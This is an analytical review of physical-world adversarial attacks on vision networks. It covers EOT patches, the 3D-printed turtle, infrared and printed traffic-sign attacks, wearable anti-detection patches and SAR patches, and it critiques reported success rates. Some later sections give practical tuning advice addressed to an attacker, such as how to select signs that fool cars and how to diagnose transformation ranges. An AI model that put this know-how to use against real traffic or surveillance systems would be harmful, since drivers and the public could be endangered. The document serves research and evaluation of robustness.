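In December 2017, Brown and colleagues presented an adversarial patch designed to work in any scene, like a universal perturbation, and at different sizes, angles and positions. They describe their method as a variant of EOT. It uses ImageNet photographs as scenes and computer-generated positions, scales and rotations for the patch.

In the main test, the researchers placed patches at random locations in 400 test images for each patch size, with "toaster" as the target. They compared a patch trained on five networks with patches trained on one network, and with patches trained on four and tested on a fifth. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster. It fooled the networks much less often than patches of the same size, so adding a toaster to the scene does not fully explain the patches' effect.

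They also printed a patch and put it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterward. This demonstration used known networks. The patch sometimes also fooled a commercial phone app it was not designed to fool, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

An attack that works under so many conditions needs a large perturbation. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an attack that changed a single pixel of a tiny image, but only had to fool one network on one picture in one position. Their printable patch came with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, so it was not meant to work at every angle. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for testing networks, follows Brown and colleagues in optimizing its patches over different images and affine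 transformations.

### Photographs or simulated views

The methods can now be set side by side.

| Method | What varies | Source of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Portraits of one wearer | Fixed set of photographs |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Subject of the picture | 10,000 fixed photographs |
| Evtimov and colleagues, first version | Views of one sign | 34 fixed photographs |
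| Evtimov and colleagues, final version | Views of one sign | Photographs and synthetic changes |
| Athalye and Sutskever, ensemble | Zoom | Five fixed computed views |
| Athalye and Sutskever, EOT | Zoom | New computed views at each step |
| Brown and colleagues | Scene, place, size and angle | Photographs with random computed placements |

Photographs capture effects that nobody has to think of in advance, such as uneven shadows, glare, dirt and the blur of a particular lens. Evtimov and colleagues warn in the final version of their paper that purely synthetic sampling can miss subtle physical effects. Photographs also preserve real combinations of distance, angle and light, which sampling each of these independently does not reproduce.

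But the road-sign attack uses photographs of a clean sign and adds the perturbation by computer afterwards, so the photographs show how light falls on the sign but not on the stickers. Hingun and colleagues later found that this makes the attack look stronger than it is, unless the program also adjusts the perturbation to the light.

Evtimov and colleagues had the problem when they made the stickers. White areas printed on ordinary paper came out darker in photographs than in the optimization, so they switched to photo paper. At steep angles and long distances, resizing the image blended the stickers with their surroundings, so they enlarged the stickers by hand. Both changes improved the attack, and the reported success rates include them. They could have simulated the loss from resizing, because the attacker knows exactly how the network's input is resized.

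Simulation also avoids the need to photograph every object under many conditions, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues point out may be expensive or impossible. A photograph of a three-dimensional object also lacks the map from texture to image pixels that a renderer supplies. Photographs were practical for flat signs because cropping and resizing can roughly line up the views.

Simulated views require only computing time, but an error in the simulation affects all of them. If the program never draws a shadow across half the sign, the perturbation will not be optimized to survive one. Sampling more views can fix the overfitting that made the five-level ensemble fail, but this problem requires a better model of the scene.

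The two approaches cannot be compared by their published success rates, because the groups attacked different objects and networks. The final road-sign attack used both kinds of sample. Another way to combine them is to use the angles and lighting that Hingun and colleagues measured in street photographs, which avoids taking new photographs for every attack.

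## Success rates in simulation and in photographs

An EOT attack has separate success rates for simulated views and for photographs of the physical object. Most papers concentrate on simulation, because a program can test thousands of views in minutes. Physical tests require printing and photographing objects, so they usually cover only a few. The 2018 EOT paper reports both.

### Inception v3 under random transformations

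Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues took the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, drew a random target class for each and computed an adversarial version with EOT. They applied 1,000 new random transformations to each adversarial image and gave the results to Inception v3, which classifies 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. For 3D objects such as a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, they tested 200 pairs of object and target class, rendering the texture for each pair in 100 new poses.

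| | True class | Target class (adversariality) | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat images, original | 70.0% | 0.01% | 30.0% |
| Flat images, adversarial | 0.9% | 96.4% | 2.7% |
| Solid objects, original | 68.8% | 0.01% | 31.2% |
| Solid objects, adversarial | 1.1% | 83.4% | 15.5% |

The network also misclassified about 30% of the transformed views of the originals. But it almost never chose the attacker's target for them, so chance explains practically none of the adversariality.

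Adversariality varied much more across the 200 textures for solid objects than across the flat images, with standard deviations of 21.7 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Most textures had high adversariality, but a minority scored much lower.

The researchers' method of choosing textures puts a rough lower bound on the size of that minority. If every pair had reached 90% adversariality at one of the four penalty settings, the mean would have been at least about 90%. The actual mean was 83.4%, which implies that at least 15 or so of the 200 pairs failed at all four settings. But the network predicted the true class in only 1.1% of poses, so a texture that missed its target usually still caused an error.

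These tests used new transformations from the same distribution as the optimizer. They show that the adversarial examples generalize to new views of the same kind, which the five-level ensemble had failed to do. The tests did not cover whether the examples also work in front of a camera.

### The turtle and the baseball

The researchers 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, then photographed each 100 times. Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs, as another wrong class in 16% and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59%, as another wrong class in 31% and as a baseball in 10%. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the printing material and the surroundings do not explain the errors.

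Many of the other wrong answers were related to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". An attacker who only wanted the turtle to look like some kind of gun would count part of the 16% as successes. The network often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

The photographers walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and the paper says in a footnote that it does not call these views random. If the views had been random and independent, 82 successes out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 73 to 88%, and 59 out of 100 with about 49 to 68%. The real uncertainty is larger, because photographs from neighbouring positions resemble each other and the photographers chose the positions.

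The bigger problem is that the test used only two objects, which more photographs would not fix. Given the spread among simulated textures, a gap of 23 points between two prints is unremarkable, and a third print could easily have done worse than both. The test also used a single network whose gradients the attackers knew. The results prove that a solid object can fool a known classifier from most sides, which nobody had shown before. They are weak support for the paper's claim that such objects are "a practical concern for real world systems", since testing two prints on one network cannot establish how often the attack would work on other objects or networks.

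### From the proxy distribution to a camera

The small difference between the turtle's 82% and the 83.4% for simulated objects does not show that little was lost in printing, because the 83.4% is an average over 200 other textures, which the researchers optimized for a narrower distribution without camera noise or printing errors. Measuring the loss would require the simulated and photographed success rates of the same texture, in the same mix of views.

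The mix matters because a success rate is an average. Sort the possible views into kinds v, such as "close, from the side". Let p(v) be the share of each kind in the proxy distribution and r(v) its share in reality. Let A_sim(v) and A_real(v) be the success rates within each kind, simulated and photographed, and let A_sim and A_real without the v be the overall rates. The difference between the overall rates splits into two sums:

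$$A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{sim}}=\sum_v\big(r(v)-p(v)\big)A_{\text{real}}(v)+\sum_v p(v)\big(A_{\text{real}}(v)-A_{\text{sim}}(v)\big)$$

The first sum is the error from simulating the wrong mix of views. The second is the error from simulating each view inaccurately, with wrong colours, missing shadows or less blur than the real lens produces.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of simulated near views and 90% of simulated far views, and the simulation samples both equally often. In reality, it succeeds in 40% of near views and 80% of far views, and 80% of views are far. The real success rate is then 72%. Inaccurate rendering lowers the rate by 30 points, but the real mix of views raises it by 12 because it includes more far views, where the attack works more often. A small overall gap can therefore hide large errors, as in the *AdvScene* comparison of pasted and printed patches.

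For the turtle and the baseball, the second sum includes any printing errors that the wide colour ranges in T did not cover. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues also photographed the turtle under three very different lighting conditions, and Inception v3 classified it as a rifle each time. This is some evidence that the turtle stays adversarial when the lighting changes, but three photographs are too few to establish how the success rate depends on lighting.

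### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Zimmer and colleagues came close to measuring one part of the second sum separately. In their attack, squares on a printed film block part of an infrared lamp's light. Drivers cannot see the resulting pattern, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, mainly in the red channel. The researchers photographed signs with the lamp on and off, at ambient light levels from 100 to 6,000 lux, and fitted a simple model to the pairs:

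$$\mathrm{IR}_c=\mathrm{VIS}_c+\rho_c\,\mathrm{VIS}_r$$

VIS_c and IR_c are the values of colour channel c with the lamp off and on, and VIS_r is the red value with the lamp off. The fitted factor ρ_c falls as the ambient light gets brighter, because the lamp's power is fixed.

They then compared attacks using photographs of real infrared light with attacks using the model's simulation of it. Every attack with real light succeeded, while 88 to 94% of the simulated ones did, depending on the number of squares, so simulation can underestimate an attack. The comparison covers only the light, although the researchers call their model a "tight worst-case emulation" of reality. A program placed the squares in both versions, so the test left out the film, its alignment with the sign and changes of view.

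The physical experiments included all three. The researchers optimized the patterns with EOT over the road-based ranges described earlier. They made ten patterns for each of five goals. Each targeted goal used one pair of signs, such as a 100 km/h limit made to look like 30. They filmed the signs in a basement and in a parking lot, both at about 1,000 lux.

| Goal | Basement | Parking lot | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
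|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign to speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| No sign detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The first two columns of results give the share of the ten patterns that worked from a fixed camera position, four metres in front of the sign and two metres to the side. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 74%. The other two columns give the share of video frames in which the patterns worked as the car approached from 30 metres, which covers far more images but only ten patterns per goal. In a separate outdoor test, seven of ten patterns made a yield sign look like a priority-road sign.

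Nine of ten patterns still worked with a second camera. When the researchers moved the first camera between four and nine metres from the sign and half a metre to either side, the average success rate was over 90% in almost all positions. Some failures came from reflections of the infrared lamp on the sign, which the transformations in T did not include.

In simulation, the hardest goal was getting a German stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, with a success rate of at most 76.42%. All ten physical patterns achieved it. These results do not show that the attack is easier in the physical world, because the simulated tests used eight target speeds and 150 images for each class of sign, while the physical test used a single pair of signs, larger images and patterns optimized for robustness.

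The most serious limit is ambient light. The lamp's patterns were clearly visible up to about 1,100 lux, but daylight often exceeds 10,000. The high success rates therefore apply to dusk, heavy cloud or deep shade, and to cameras without infrared filters.

### Edge patches on printed signs

*The Outline of Deception* reports a smaller physical test with ordinary ink. Its edge patches cover less than 10% of the image on average. The researchers attacked four networks on 265 images from 53 classes of Chinese traffic signs. The highest simulated success rates during 100 rounds of training ranged from 80.08% against ResNet50 to 91.95% against MobileNet, with 84.09% against Gtsrb-CNN.

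The physical test used signs attacked through Gtsrb-CNN, printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone in daylight. Each class of sign had 18 photographs, taken at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and viewing angles of 0 and ±15 degrees. The attack succeeded on Gtsrb-CNN in 78.3% of the cropped photographs. All the networks correctly classified the matching photographs of clean signs.

A fairer comparison puts the loss from printing at about 20 points, from close to 100% to 78.3%. Starting from 84.09% would give a loss of only six points, but that figure covers all 265 images, including those on which the attack failed, while the researchers printed only the examples that had transferred best to other networks. The starting point is close to 100% because successful examples still worked almost perfectly on their own network when the researchers retested them digitally.

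The printed signs also fooled networks that the attacker had not used. The success rate was 43.3% on MobileNet, 46.7% on ResNet18 and 51.7% on ResNet50, compared with up to 74.0% in the digital transfer tests. All four physical rates are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests a small sample, perhaps 180 photographs of ten signs.

The test only partly matched the transformations used in the optimization. The photographs varied how far the sign was tilted away from the camera, whereas the optimizer had rotated the flat image by up to 15 degrees but never tilted it. Success was still similar at all angles, probably because a tilt of 15 degrees narrows a sign by only about 3%. Success fell with distance. A more distant sign has fewer pixels before the program enlarges the crop, so it loses detail, and the optimization included neither blur nor lower resolution.

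The test distances were also short. If the printed signs were about 20 centimetres wide and a real sign is 60, then 1.5 metres in the test corresponds to 4.5 metres on the road, which leaves a driver little time to react.

### Success rates from simulation alone

Other recent papers aim at physical attacks but test them only on a computer. *Vision Transformers*, from September 2025, tests patches that someone might wear on clothing to avoid detection by cameras. The researchers fine-tuned four vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares and relate every square to every other, to decide whether an image shows a person. They simulated creases in the fabric as well as the usual changes of size, angle and lighting.

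The patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The network that missed the fewest was trained on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. An otherwise similar network trained on the usual ImageNet missed 66.40%. The researchers suggest that more varied training data helps, but the evidence comes from only this pair, because the other two networks also differed in training method.

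It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the patch's pattern rather than its size. The test program placed each patch at a random position and scaled it to between 30 and 60% of the image's size, large enough to cover much of a person. A plain grey square of that size might also cause many errors. The researchers leave tests of printed patches to future work, along with controls of this kind, such as the picture of a real toaster that Brown and colleagues used.

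An attack on satellite-style radar is even further from a physical test. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attack ship detectors that use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes recorded along a flight path. They optimized their patches with EOT over random crops, rotations and brightness factors from 0.7 to 1.4.

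On 100 test images, the patches lowered the detector's mean average precision from 97.9% to 37.2%. This score combines how many ships the detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. A detection counts as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough. The best competing patch lowered the score only to 64.0%. But the program used each ship's true position to place and size the new patches, while it placed the competing ones at random, so part of the advantage may come from placement.

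An attacker could not print such a patch and would instead have to send a jamming signal that mixes with the echoes in just the right way to darken parts of the final image. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this step but did not attempt it, so "physically realizable" in the title describes an aim. Their transformations also leave out errors in the timing or power of the jamming signal, which a real attacker would have to expect.

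### How distance, angle and light affect printed patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports more varied physical tests. The researchers printed 30 types of patches and photographed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, from angles between −90 and 90 degrees and under five levels of light. The detector's average precision rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Distance normally makes detection harder, so the attack must have weakened enough to more than offset that effect.

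The patches were most effective when they faced the camera. Even with defences on, average precision within 30 degrees of the frontal view was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attack. The usual gain-and-offset model does not predict this, because a higher gain enlarges the perturbation along with the rest of the image. Glare or the phone's automatic exposure may be responsible.

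If the researchers divided the 540 frames evenly, each patch got 18. Five light levels and three distances make 15 combinations at a single angle, so the separate trends for distance, angle and light are more reliable than any conclusion about how the three combine.

A better simulation of the printed colours may not be enough to predict such results. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that how a printed patch looked in a photograph depended strongly on the surroundings and the camera. The researchers compared the original digital patches with simple digital imitations of the printed ones. At the same position in the scene, both versions affected the detector about equally, which did not match the results with real patches. Something other than the printed colours, or at least something the simple imitations missed, must have caused the difference.

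### Realistic placement and commercial systems

Hingun and colleagues argue, based on their traffic-sign benchmark, that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier papers suggested, and that success in a simple simulation does not predict success under realistic conditions. Earlier evaluations often ignored a sign's pose, position in the scene or lighting.

The results without the lighting adjustment support the second claim, because careless rendering inflated the success rates. The evidence for the first claim, about the size of the threat, is weaker because the benchmark is a simulation and a more thorough attacker might do better.

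Another difficulty in tests on real cars is that the attacker usually cannot inspect the recognition system. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used EOT on their own networks and hoped that the signs would also fool a car's built-in system. Printing hundreds of signs would have been expensive, so they first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen. They filmed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at horizontal angles of up to 45 degrees, and ran the images through another network.

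For each candidate, they counted only the camera positions from which this network read the clean sign correctly. They kept the roughly 100 candidates that the network misread from more than 90% of these positions, then chose by hand which ones to print at full size. On a test track, they drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h, in different lane positions and at different times of day. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's system.

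That rate is for heavily selected signs. Even if the researchers had printed all 100, the successful ones would have made up less than 3% of the original candidates, although some of the rejected signs might also have fooled the car. The experiment shows a real weakness, because an attacker can select signs in the same way, but it doesn't measure how often an unselected EOT sign would work.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the system displayed the target speed or froze for about a minute, an unexpected effect of some signs, and as a failure if the system ignored it. Signs that worked did so on almost every lap, despite changes in speed, position and light. The outcome therefore depended more on the sign than on the view, which is another reason why 100 photographs of one turtle are weak evidence about other objects.

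*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is a feature called spatial memorization, in which the system remembers a sign it has recognized at a certain place.

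If a car's system remembers the signs it detects, an attack's success rate over a whole approach can differ greatly from its success rate per frame. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, the car records 30 frames on its approach, and the system stores the sign after a single detection. If the frames were independent, the sign would stay hidden for the whole approach about 21% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there. Under the same assumptions, a success rate of 5% per frame would make the system store the false sign on about 79% of approaches. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the true figures would be closer to the rates per frame.

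## How the width of the distribution affects the attack

In EOT, one perturbation has to work in every view the attacker samples. A narrow range of views allows a small perturbation, but the perturbation may fail as soon as the camera leaves that range. To cover a wider range, the attacker needs a larger perturbation or has to accept less success in each view. This trade-off is easiest to calculate for a rotating flat picture.

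### Rotation with a linear score

Suppose, as in Luo and colleagues' linear account, that the perturbation changes the network's score by w·t(δ), where w holds one weight for each pixel value. The transformation t rotates the picture by an angle θ, which the attacker draws uniformly between −a and a. For simplicity, the attacker maximizes the mean score instead of the mean log probability. Rotating the perturbation one way has the same effect on the score as rotating the weights the other way. The mean effect is therefore w̄·δ, where w̄ is the average of the rotated weights over that range of angles.

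Now let the weights be positive on one side of the picture and negative on the other, varying as cos φ with the angle φ around the centre. With a in radians, their average is

$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\cos(\varphi+\theta)\,d\theta=\frac{\sin a}{a}\cos\varphi$$

Averaging multiplies all the weights by sin(a)/a, so their pattern stays the same. The best perturbation is therefore the same as for a single view, but its mean effect is only sin(a)/a times as large. To restore the mean effect, the attacker has to multiply the budget by a/sin(a).

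| Range of rotation | Mean effect kept | Budget for the same mean effect | Effect at the edge, original budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±22.5° | 97% | × 1.03 | 92% |
| ±45° | 90% | × 1.11 | 71% |
| ±90° | 64% | × 1.57 | 0% |
| ±150° | 19% | × 5.2 | −87% |
| ±180° | 0% | no budget is enough | −100% |

The mean effect can be misleading for wide ranges of rotation. At ±150°, multiplying the budget by 5.2 restores the mean effect, but it also makes the perturbation push the score harder in the wrong direction in views rotated by more than 90°, which make up 40% of the range.

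### Fine and coarse patterns

How much a wide range of angles weakens the attack also depends on how fine the pattern of weights is. If the weights go through m cycles from positive to negative and back around the centre, the factor becomes sin(ma)/(ma). A pattern with ten cycles keeps only 18% of its effect at ±22.5°, and only if the attacker reverses its sign. The attacker then needs 5.6 times the budget for the same mean effect, compared with 1.03 times for the one-cycle pattern.

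Suppose a network's weights combine a one-cycle pattern with an eight-cycle pattern that is three times as strong, and the perturbation's L2 norm can be at most 1. A single-view attack uses both patterns, but mainly the eight-cycle one. Over rotations of ±22.5°, the eight-cycle pattern averages to exactly zero, so EOT uses only the one-cycle pattern.

| Angle | Effect of the single-view perturbation | Effect of the EOT perturbation |
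|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.16 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 15° | −1.12 | 0.97 |
| 22.5° | −2.55 | 0.92 |
| Mean over ±22.5° | 0.31 | 0.97 |

If an effect of 0.9 is enough to change the label, the EOT perturbation works over the whole range, and the single-view one works only up to about 10°. If an effect of 2 is needed, the EOT perturbation fails everywhere, while the single-view one still works up to about 7°. The EOT perturbation would need about 2.2 times the budget to reach an effect of 2 across the whole range.

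### Why the turtle worked from all sides

The attackers optimized the 3D-printed turtle for any rotation, and Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in most photographs. In the one-cycle example, by contrast, no perturbation can have a positive mean effect over a full circle. The results differ mainly because neural networks are not linear.

Suppose a network has four detectors for the same pattern, each a quarter turn from the next, and uses the largest of their four responses. At any angle, one detector is within 45° of the pattern, so the pattern always keeps at least 71% of its full effect, and 90% on average. A linear score would add the four responses, which would cancel exactly. Inception v3 contains steps that take the largest of several values, and its training photographs show objects in many orientations, so it can recognize some features at more than one angle.

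A solid object also gives the attacker more freedom. The left side of the turtle's shell is visible mostly from the left, so the attacker can colour it with little regard for views from the right. Even for a flat picture and a linear score, rotation leaves some patterns, such as concentric rings, unchanged. The required budget therefore depends on how much the views conflict, which the number of degrees in the range only roughly indicates.

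### Perturbation size in the first experiments

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues state as a general rule that "the larger the distribution, the larger the perturbation required". For example, an image that has to survive rotations of up to 30° needs a smaller perturbation than one that has to survive rotation, translation and rescaling together. They also write that solid objects generally need larger changes to their texture than flat images need to their pixels. They do not report attacks over progressively wider ranges, so the paper does not show how fast the required perturbation grows as the distribution widens.

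The results for flat images and simulated solid objects seem to offer a comparison. The mean distance per pixel between original and adversarial versions, measured in the LAB colour space, was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat images and about 100 times larger, 5.9 × 10⁻³, for solid objects. The solid objects still had lower adversariality.

But the two experiments also differed in the kinds of object attacked and in how the researchers set the visibility penalty. The flat images had to withstand random noise, which the listed ranges for simulated solid objects do not include, so the range for solid objects was not wider in every respect. The factor of 100 is consistent with the rule, but it does not isolate the effect of extra viewing angles.

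The attack can still succeed when the distribution includes more kinds of change. In his OpenAI post, Athalye first made a cat picture that stayed adversarial at all the chosen scales, although he changed only the cat's pixels. He then added random rotations, translations, noise and shifts in brightness, and the same method produced a single image that worked under the whole mixture. These demonstrations show that one perturbation can cover a fairly wide distribution, but they do not show how much larger the second perturbation had to be.

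### When the distribution is too large

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues note that EOT can fail if the budget is too small or the distribution is too "large". Their example of too large a distribution is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. The network's input then doesn't depend on the attacker's image, so the gradient is zero for every sample, and the success rate is how often the network outputs the target class for pure noise.

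A partial version shows how the two failures are related. Let u be a picture of random pixel values and let

$$t(x)=(1-q)\,x+q\,u$$

The perturbation then keeps a fraction 1 − q of its size. To get the same effect, the attacker needs twice the budget at q = 0.5 and ten times the budget at q = 0.9, which turns 8/255 into 80/255, almost a third of the full brightness range. The required budget grows without limit as q approaches 1, and the perturbation becomes obvious to a person long before then. This calculation leaves out the noise's own effect on the network.

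In this example, the distribution is too large because its transformations destroy information. Even a slight blur can completely erase a fine perturbation, while rotating the picture by any angle up to a full turn loses only the corners.

### A sweep of distortion strength

The clearest measurements of the effect of width come from an attack on networks that the attacker cannot inspect. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on it and seven other networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks and a budget of 16/255. In each of ten steps, they averaged the gradients from 20 random perspective views.

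Each view was created by moving the corners of the picture by random amounts, sometimes independently and sometimes together. The distortion rate sets how far a corner can move. At a rate of 0.6, a corner can move by up to 30% of the picture's width and height, or about 90 pixels horizontally and vertically in a 299-pixel image. At 0.9, the top edge can shrink to a tenth of its original length.

The table gives average success rates for selected distortion rates. The "other convolutional networks" are DenseNet-121, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2, and the last four networks use transformer designs.

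| Distortion rate | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformer networks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.3% | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 98.8% | 60.2% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.2% | 64.2% | 81.8% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 99.3% | 66.4% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 99.3% | 64.8% | 82.1% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 98.2% | 57.6% | 78.1% |

Success on the other networks rises with width, peaks at 0.6 and then falls. Almost all of this change comes from the transformers, which differ most from ResNet-50. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change, because the average for the transformers fell by nearly 9 percentage points between 0.6 and 0.9, while the standard deviation over five runs at a rate of 0.6 was at most 0.5 points for any network.

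Liang and colleagues suggest that weak distortion adds too little variety, while very strong distortion produces views with unreliable gradients. Sample size is another possible cause. Gradients tend to vary more across a wider range of views, so an average of 20 contains more error, and ten steps give the errors little chance to cancel. Liang and colleagues used 20 views and ten steps at every width, so their sweep cannot distinguish a range that is too wide from one that needs more samples.

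In the sweep, the attackers distorted the image only while computing the perturbation, then gave the networks the finished image without distortion. The results therefore show whether optimizing over varied views helps a perturbation fool other networks, but not how often it still fools a network when a moving camera changes the view.

The 100% success on ResNet-50 also leaves open whether a wider distribution weakens the attack. An untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255 is so easy in a single view that the perturbation can lose much of its strength there and still succeed. A sweep with a smaller budget or a chosen target class would be more likely to reveal any such loss.

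Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of three other distortions. Affine changes worked best at a rate of about 0.3, where the average success rate was about 76%. Thin-plate splines, which bend the picture smoothly around a grid of nine control points, peaked below 75% at a displacement of about 0.25. Elastic deformation, which shifts every pixel along a smoothed random field, was tested at strengths from 10 to 80 and peaked below 70% at about 30. Perspective changes reached 80.7% when all four corners moved independently.

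Each distortion therefore worked best at an intermediate strength within the tested range. The elastic field did worst even though it has by far the most free parameters. The researchers think that bending straight lines and breaking up shapes makes the gradients less useful, whereas a perspective change keeps lines straight.

### Failures that only look like excess width

An attack can also become less effective at large distortions because of a mistake in its objective. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, studied this problem in object detection and semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. When an attack rotates a street scene, a car in it moves to new pixels. If the true labels don't move with it, the loss compares the network's output with labels in the wrong places, which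 makes the gradient wrong.

They tested several attacks with and without moving the labels. The table shows two of these attacks, computed on the network DeepLabV3 and tested on nine networks with street scenes from the Cityscapes collection. DEM uses mild transformations, while BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the average score was 66.20%.

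| Attack | Labels left in place | Labels moved with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| DEM, mild transformations | 8.25% | 6.59% |
| BSR, large transformations | 39.96% | 10.14% |

Moving the labels closed about nine tenths of the gap between the two attacks, so it would be wrong to conclude from the middle column alone that BSR's transformations were far too large. With the labels left in place, BSR failed even on DeepLabV3, whose gradients it used. Its score there fell from 38.62% to 3.90% after the correction.

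The same correction strengthened attacks on object detectors, for which the program has to move the true bounding boxes with the picture. Image classifiers do not need this step because a rotated cat is still labeled a cat. An earlier attack on detectors had limited rotation to 7° and enlargement to a factor of 1.1. Liang and Pun do not test whether such limits are still useful once the boxes move.

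### Success outside the optimized range

An attack can still work from views outside the range it was optimized for. The edge patches in *The Outline of Deception* worked under a small tilt that the optimizer never simulated, although Evtimov and colleagues' stop-sign lettering failed at close distances that their photographs covered poorly.

The lettering may also have failed for other reasons, such as the camera's focus. Isolating the effect of width requires attacks that differ only in their range of transformations, tested on the same views inside and outside that range.

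Zimmer and colleagues tested infrared patterns at different angles, distances and light levels, but not outside the conditions the patterns were optimized for. The fixed cameras viewed the patterns at angles of about 10 to 27 degrees, well inside the optimized range of ±35 degrees, so the high success rates show only that the patterns work within that range. In the simulated tests, they optimized new patterns for each light level. The lower success in bright light therefore reflects the lamp's weaker effect and does not show how a finished pattern would perform in light it was not optimized for.

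In the camera tests, when the sign was four metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the side, an angle of 32 degrees, part of it was already outside the picture. A much wider range of angles would have prepared the patterns for views that this forward-facing camera could not fully record. Zimmer and colleagues modelled only effects with ranges they could justify, because they found that overly complex transformations made it hard for the optimizer to reach a good solution.

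### How to tell if a range is too narrow

An attacker can check the range by first testing the finished perturbation in simulation, well beyond the range used to compute it. If that range was ±20 degrees, the test could cover ±60 degrees in steps of 5. Changing one parameter at a time shows where the attack's success rate begins to fall. Some tests should also combine extreme values, because a sign that remains adversarial when it is small or dim may fail when it is both.

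The next step is to record the angle, distance and light of each real photograph and simulate the photographs in which the attack failed. If the attack also fails in simulation and those conditions lie outside the range used in the optimization, the range is probably too narrow. If the attack succeeds in simulation, the simulation is missing something, such as glare or a printing error, and wider angles are unlikely to help.

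These comparisons need enough photographs. Suppose the attack succeeds in 90% of views inside the range and 70% outside. With 100 independent photographs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is clear. With 18 of each, the standard error is about 13 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.

A range that is too wide looks different, because success is low even near the middle of the range and in simulation. The attacker can then change one setting at a time:

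- If more samples or more steps raise the success rate, the optimization had not finished.
- If only a larger budget helps, the views conflict, and the attacker has to choose between visibility and coverage.
- If none of these helps, the transformations may destroy too much of the perturbation, or the loss may contain an error like the misplaced labels.

### Widening the range step by step

An attacker who needs a wide range of transformations can start with a narrow one and widen it during the optimization. At the start of a targeted attack, the target class has a probability close to zero in every view. If the range is wide, the gradients from different views may largely cancel, which slows progress. The gradients agree more when the range is narrow, so the optimizer can quickly find a pattern that works near the original view and then extend it to other views.

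The logarithm in the EOT objective helps when the distribution is widened in steps, because it gives more weight to new views where the attack does not yet work. In a model with two classes, the gradient of the log probability is 1 − P times the gradient of the score, where P is the probability of the target class. A view with P at 99% therefore gets a weight of 0.01, while a new view at the edge of the distribution with P at 10% gets a weight of 0.9, or 90 times as much.

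Starting with a narrow range and widening it later can hinder the attack. A narrow range favours fine patterns, which the optimizer must replace when the range widens. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, a pixel at one limit needs 16 steps to reach the other. The optimizer may also settle on a pattern that works well near the original view but cannot be extended to a wider range without first getting worse.

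With a linear score and two classes, the schedule would make no difference to the final success rate, given enough steps, because the mean log probability would have no separate peaks where the optimizer could get stuck. Any lasting benefit must therefore come from the nonlinearity of real networks, and its size has to be measured. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues kept their ranges fixed during each attack, as did Liang and colleagues, so their results do not show whether widening the range helps.

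A simple test of whether widening the range gradually helps could start from Athalye's guacamole cat, for which he used a fixed range of ±45 degrees. A second attack could widen the range from ±5 to ±45 degrees over the first 200 of the 300 steps and use the full range for the last 100. Both attacks would compute the same number of gradients and have the same perturbation budget, so comparing their success rates on new rotations, across many images and targets, would measure the effect of the gradual widening.

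## Which transformations to include and how to weight them

An attacker has to decide which kinds of transformation to simulate, how often to sample each one, and how wide to make its range. These choices matter because experiments since 2017 have found that robustness carries over between some transformations but not others, and sometimes in only one direction.

### Robustness to changes the optimizer never saw

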